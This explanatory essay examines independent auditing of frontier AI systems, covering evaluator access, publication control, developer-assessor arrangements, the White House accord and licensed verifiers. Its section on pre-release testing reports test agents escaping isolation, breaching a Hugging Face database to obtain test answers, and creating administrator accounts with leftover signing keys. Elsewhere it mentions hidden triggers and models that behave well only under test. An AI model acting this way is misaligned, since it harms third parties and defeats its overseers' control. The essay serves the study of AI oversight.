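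METR accepts no payment for its work and is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a warning that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Refusing fees therefore makes METR more independent than Accenture, but not fully independent.

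### Boeing's own inspectors

The FAA, America's aviation regulator, has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The inspectors worked alongside the designers and knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid and promoted them. In a 2016 internal survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

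While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave the flight-control software behind the two later crashes more power to push the nose down, and let it act at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn the full extent of these changes until after the first crash. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. Boeing had a strong reason to keep the training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

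Boeing's inspectors had access but were not independent. The FAA was independent and had the right to see any document, but it depended on Boeing to mention what had changed. The coding agent's assessor could be in the FAA's position. If the assessor examines the agent in March and the developer trains it in April to finish tasks faster, the assessor may never think to ask about the later training. A right to see everything is therefore much more useful if the developer must also report changes, or if the assessor works close enough to the engineers to hear about them.

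After the crashes, Congress tightened the system instead of abolishing it. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing chooses, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Congress had a practical reason to keep some delegation, since the FAA could not quickly replace the inspectors' expertise. Governments that want to examine frontier AI models are similarly short of experts.

### What the assessor can see

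An assessor of the coding agent might have only the ability to give it tasks, or might have nearly everything the developer has.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What may still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answers and actions | Set tasks and inspect the results | A secret trigger, or good behaviour that the agent reserves for tests |
| Its raw reasoning, and a version without safeguards | Read any plans it writes, and see what it does when nothing blocks it | Plans it does not write down |
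| Its weights and activations | Run probes, suppress signs of test recognition, retrain a copy | Flaws that current tools cannot detect |
| Records of training and internal use | Look for rewarded deception, compare checkpoints, search logs | Anything nobody recorded |
| The developer's staff | Ask what went wrong and which results the team left out | Whatever employees do not know or will not say |

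Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that assessors should look inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does, not just how it behaves. Apollo Research (2026) adds that models' awareness of being evaluated has made this access more important.

METR (2026) had access at about the second level of the table when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Over the internet, it could use the final model and a "railfree" version and see the raw reasoning. OpenAI also sent updated answers to a questionnaire about its key safety claims. METR could learn a good deal about the model's abilities from this access, but the list of what it received includes neither weights nor training records.

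Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a safety claim requires and the access that assessors get. They coded 21 laws, standards and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which both accept behavioural tests and documents as evidence. Under such rules, a developer could support a claim that its agent has no hidden objective without letting anyone look inside the agent.

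More access would narrow this gap but not close it. In AuditBench, the large auditing test described earlier, tools that read or changed activations often did no better than plain conversation. An assessor that has the weights and finds no flaws may therefore lack a tool that works. A certificate should state what the assessor did with its access and how well those methods detect known flaws, because access alone is not evidence about the agent.

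In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the product is. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a system. The highest is continuous checking designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. A coding agent could pass an audit at the lowest level and fail one at the highest, so customers need a certificate to state the level as well as the verdict.

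Developers resist deep access mainly because an assessor could carry their secrets to a rival. Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could review the sensitive records and publish only its conclusion. The public would then have to take that conclusion on trust, which again raises the question of whether the assessor is independent. Apollo also argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that outsiders could develop those skills by examining several developers. But developers worry about assessors who also work with their rivals.

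### Before the final version

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the agents ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and on a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

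According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said its models acted as they did because they were trying to complete the evaluations. OpenAI also described agents that had gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create an administrator account.

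Outside assessors have usually tested the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like this one, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. The coding agent's developer might also use it on its own servers for months before an assessor sees it. In that time the agent could harm the developer or, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, another company that had not agreed to the risk.

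Apollo's argument is strongest for the unreleased model, which had no final version to test. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR published its evaluation of that model's final checkpoint and a railfree version on 26 June, before the attack, though it may not have tested the exact version involved. But METR was measuring performance on software tasks over an internet connection, and the danger came partly from how OpenAI had set up its own hacking test. To foresee the danger, METR would have needed access to that test environment as well as an early start.

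Apollo has an interest here, since it sells evaluations and now works inside OpenAI. The basic point doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, though, because a test of a finished product cannot prevent harm that happened during its development.

Assessors also need enough time. Outside reviewers have had anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 working days. If reviewers can check 500 of the coding agent's runs a day and find no betrayals, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the betrayal rate at 0.12% after five days and 0.03% after 20. More importantly, an assessor with 20 days who notices something odd in the first week can design a new test for it, while an assessor with only five days may have time only to note it.

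### What the assessor may publish

Suppose developers submit 5,000 of 10,000 coding agents for assessment and can block any unfavourable report. With the pass rates used earlier, 625 agents fail, of which 400 are misaligned, so someone who saw those failures would put the probability of misalignment at 64%. If the developers block those reports, the public can't tell the failed agents from the 5,000 that were never assessed, and the probability of misalignment across both groups is 16%. The favourable reports are as accurate as before, but customers lose the warning about the agents that failed.

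A developer that cannot block a report may still be able to change it. METR stated at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Readers therefore knew that something might be missing, but they could not tell what it was.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. The same fact is often both a trade secret and evidence about risk. After METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot". In his post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that the redactions make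 METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR.

That is a good reason for some of the redactions, but the public cannot tell which ones protect it and which protect the company. An assessor who has read the original can say whether the cuts were justified and whether the published part gives a fair impression. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would go further and allow only time-limited redactions to protect privacy, security, public safety and a few other interests. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board, so that a finding too sensitive to publish still reaches people who can act on it.

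### Three arrangements inside the developers

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described outside assessment mainly as testing models to confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were also letting outsiders examine their internal work. The three best-documented arrangements differ most in what the assessors may publish.

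| Assessors | Staff and dates | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced 15 October 2026 | Close to an employee's, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; redactions only in set categories, which METR can dispute in public |
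| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, agreed 16 November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |

Two researchers from METR and Redwood visited OpenAI for a pilot review. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report that is not public.

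Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs approval before publishing. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

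Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other staff cannot see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else. That makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can check the team's reasoning.

Excluding model architecture may matter more than it seems, because an assessor unaware of a change like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra could trust clean reasoning too much. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but under this arrangement the company decides when that is.

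Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but accepts that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

OpenAI's November agreements cover four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Besides its study of the largest training run, METR has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. Interpretability researchers from Goodfire will examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds more like contract work than independent assessment. The head of Transluce also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

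Apollo's terms at OpenAI are stricter than METR's at Anthropic about what employees say in conversation. Apollo can publish such a statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a week because it kept interrupting a training run. If the logs for that week are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

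OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But it can limit what Apollo sees for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

There is disagreement over whether these arrangements fulfil OpenAI's promises. After Anthropic pledged in September to admit evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed later that month. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did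 not mention the pledge.

Mowshowitz seems right, judging by the published wording. OpenAI offers its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, which is less access than an employee has. That could still be enough for a narrow question. To find out whether training rewarded deception, Apollo needs the training records, not access to the whole company. But assessors sometimes discover what they need only after they have started looking, and OpenAI has kept the right to withhold it.

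### The White House accord and the states

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

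Under the accord, the companies will meet to agree on standards and can pick their own auditors, much as banks once picked their rating agencies. The government neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single method of testing. The board committee is useful because it gives an auditor somewhere to take a finding that the company's managers would rather ignore, but it will help only if its members can understand the finding and are willing to delay a release because of it.

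The accord's deadlines are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials have met the signatories and set a date for the external auditor. A deadline can ensure that every company has an auditor, but the accord does not specify how much the auditor will see.

Some states are also making rules on outside checks. Examples include SB 315 in Illinois, laws on auditors in California and a pilot scheme in Connecticut. A law can settle matters that a contract leaves to the developer. It can stop a company from dismissing an auditor halfway through an investigation, make it a crime to mislead an auditor, and protect employees who talk to one. But if the law required only a weak audit, companies would have little reason to pay for a better one.

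### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license the assessors instead of assessing AI systems themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government would supervise the regulators and take away the licences of those that failed.

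The proposal divides the work sensibly. An elected government, which has a better claim to legitimacy than a private firm, would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Private firms could hire specialists at salaries that governments rarely pay and change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Competition would also reward firms that found cheaper ways to check training records.

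Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, campaigns for a similar system of independent verification organisations. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 Californian bill along these lines, would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to apply without forcing them to. But it would also have made a certificate valuable to a developer even if no customer believed it, as official rules did for credit ratings.

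The most serious objection is that developers, even honest ones, will choose lenient verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier passes 95% of aligned agents and 20% of misaligned ones, while a lenient one passes 97.5% and 60%. A developer who believes its coding agent is aligned will still prefer the lenient verifier, because it is half as likely to reject an aligned agent. The strict verifier then loses customers and has to relax its standards or close.

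The risk of losing customers' trust keeps a verifier careful only if customers find out soon enough when the agents it certified turn out badly. This works for restaurant inspections because diners who get food poisoning find out within days. Customers may not discover a back door in an AI system for years, if ever, and by then the verifier has collected its fees. The rating agencies also had reputations built up over decades, and the need to protect them did not prevent the agencies' failures.

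Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure results and punish regulators that let standards slip. For self-driving cars, officials could count crashes per million miles among the cars that each regulator approved. They cannot do the same for alignment, because they cannot see how many certified agents have hidden objectives. Licensing therefore works least well for the claim in the coding agent's certificate.

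Officials could test the verifiers directly instead. They might secretly submit 50 agents with planted hidden objectives among ordinary ones. The strict verifier would pass about 10 of the 50 and the lenient one about 30, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A verifier could cheat by learning to recognise the planted agents, as Volkswagen's cars detected the emissions test. The planted flaws might also be easier to find than accidental ones. Even so, such a test could expose a verifier that approved almost everything.

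Another remedy is to take the choice of verifier away from the developer. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were usually higher. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. Under this system, auditors reported much more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

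Because the researchers introduced most of these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measurements at a chimney are also easy to repeat, and a second instrument gives the true figure. An official who re-examined the coding agent would have no such instrument and might miss the same hidden objective that the first assessor missed. Random assignment and a central fund would remove the assessor's reason to be lenient, but would not make the assessor better at finding hidden objectives.

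In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to many new securities. But the final law required only a study and left the decision to the financial regulator, which never introduced the system.

Assigning verifiers would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since a verifier with guaranteed work has less reason to improve. Officials could restore some competition by giving more work to verifiers that catch more of the planted agents. They could also let developers pay into the fund in proportion to their sales, so that developers bore the cost but no verifier depended on any one developer. A shortage of qualified people would be harder to overcome. Only a few organisations are able to examine a frontier model's training records, so a lottery would often send a developer's secrets to assessors who also work for its closest rival.
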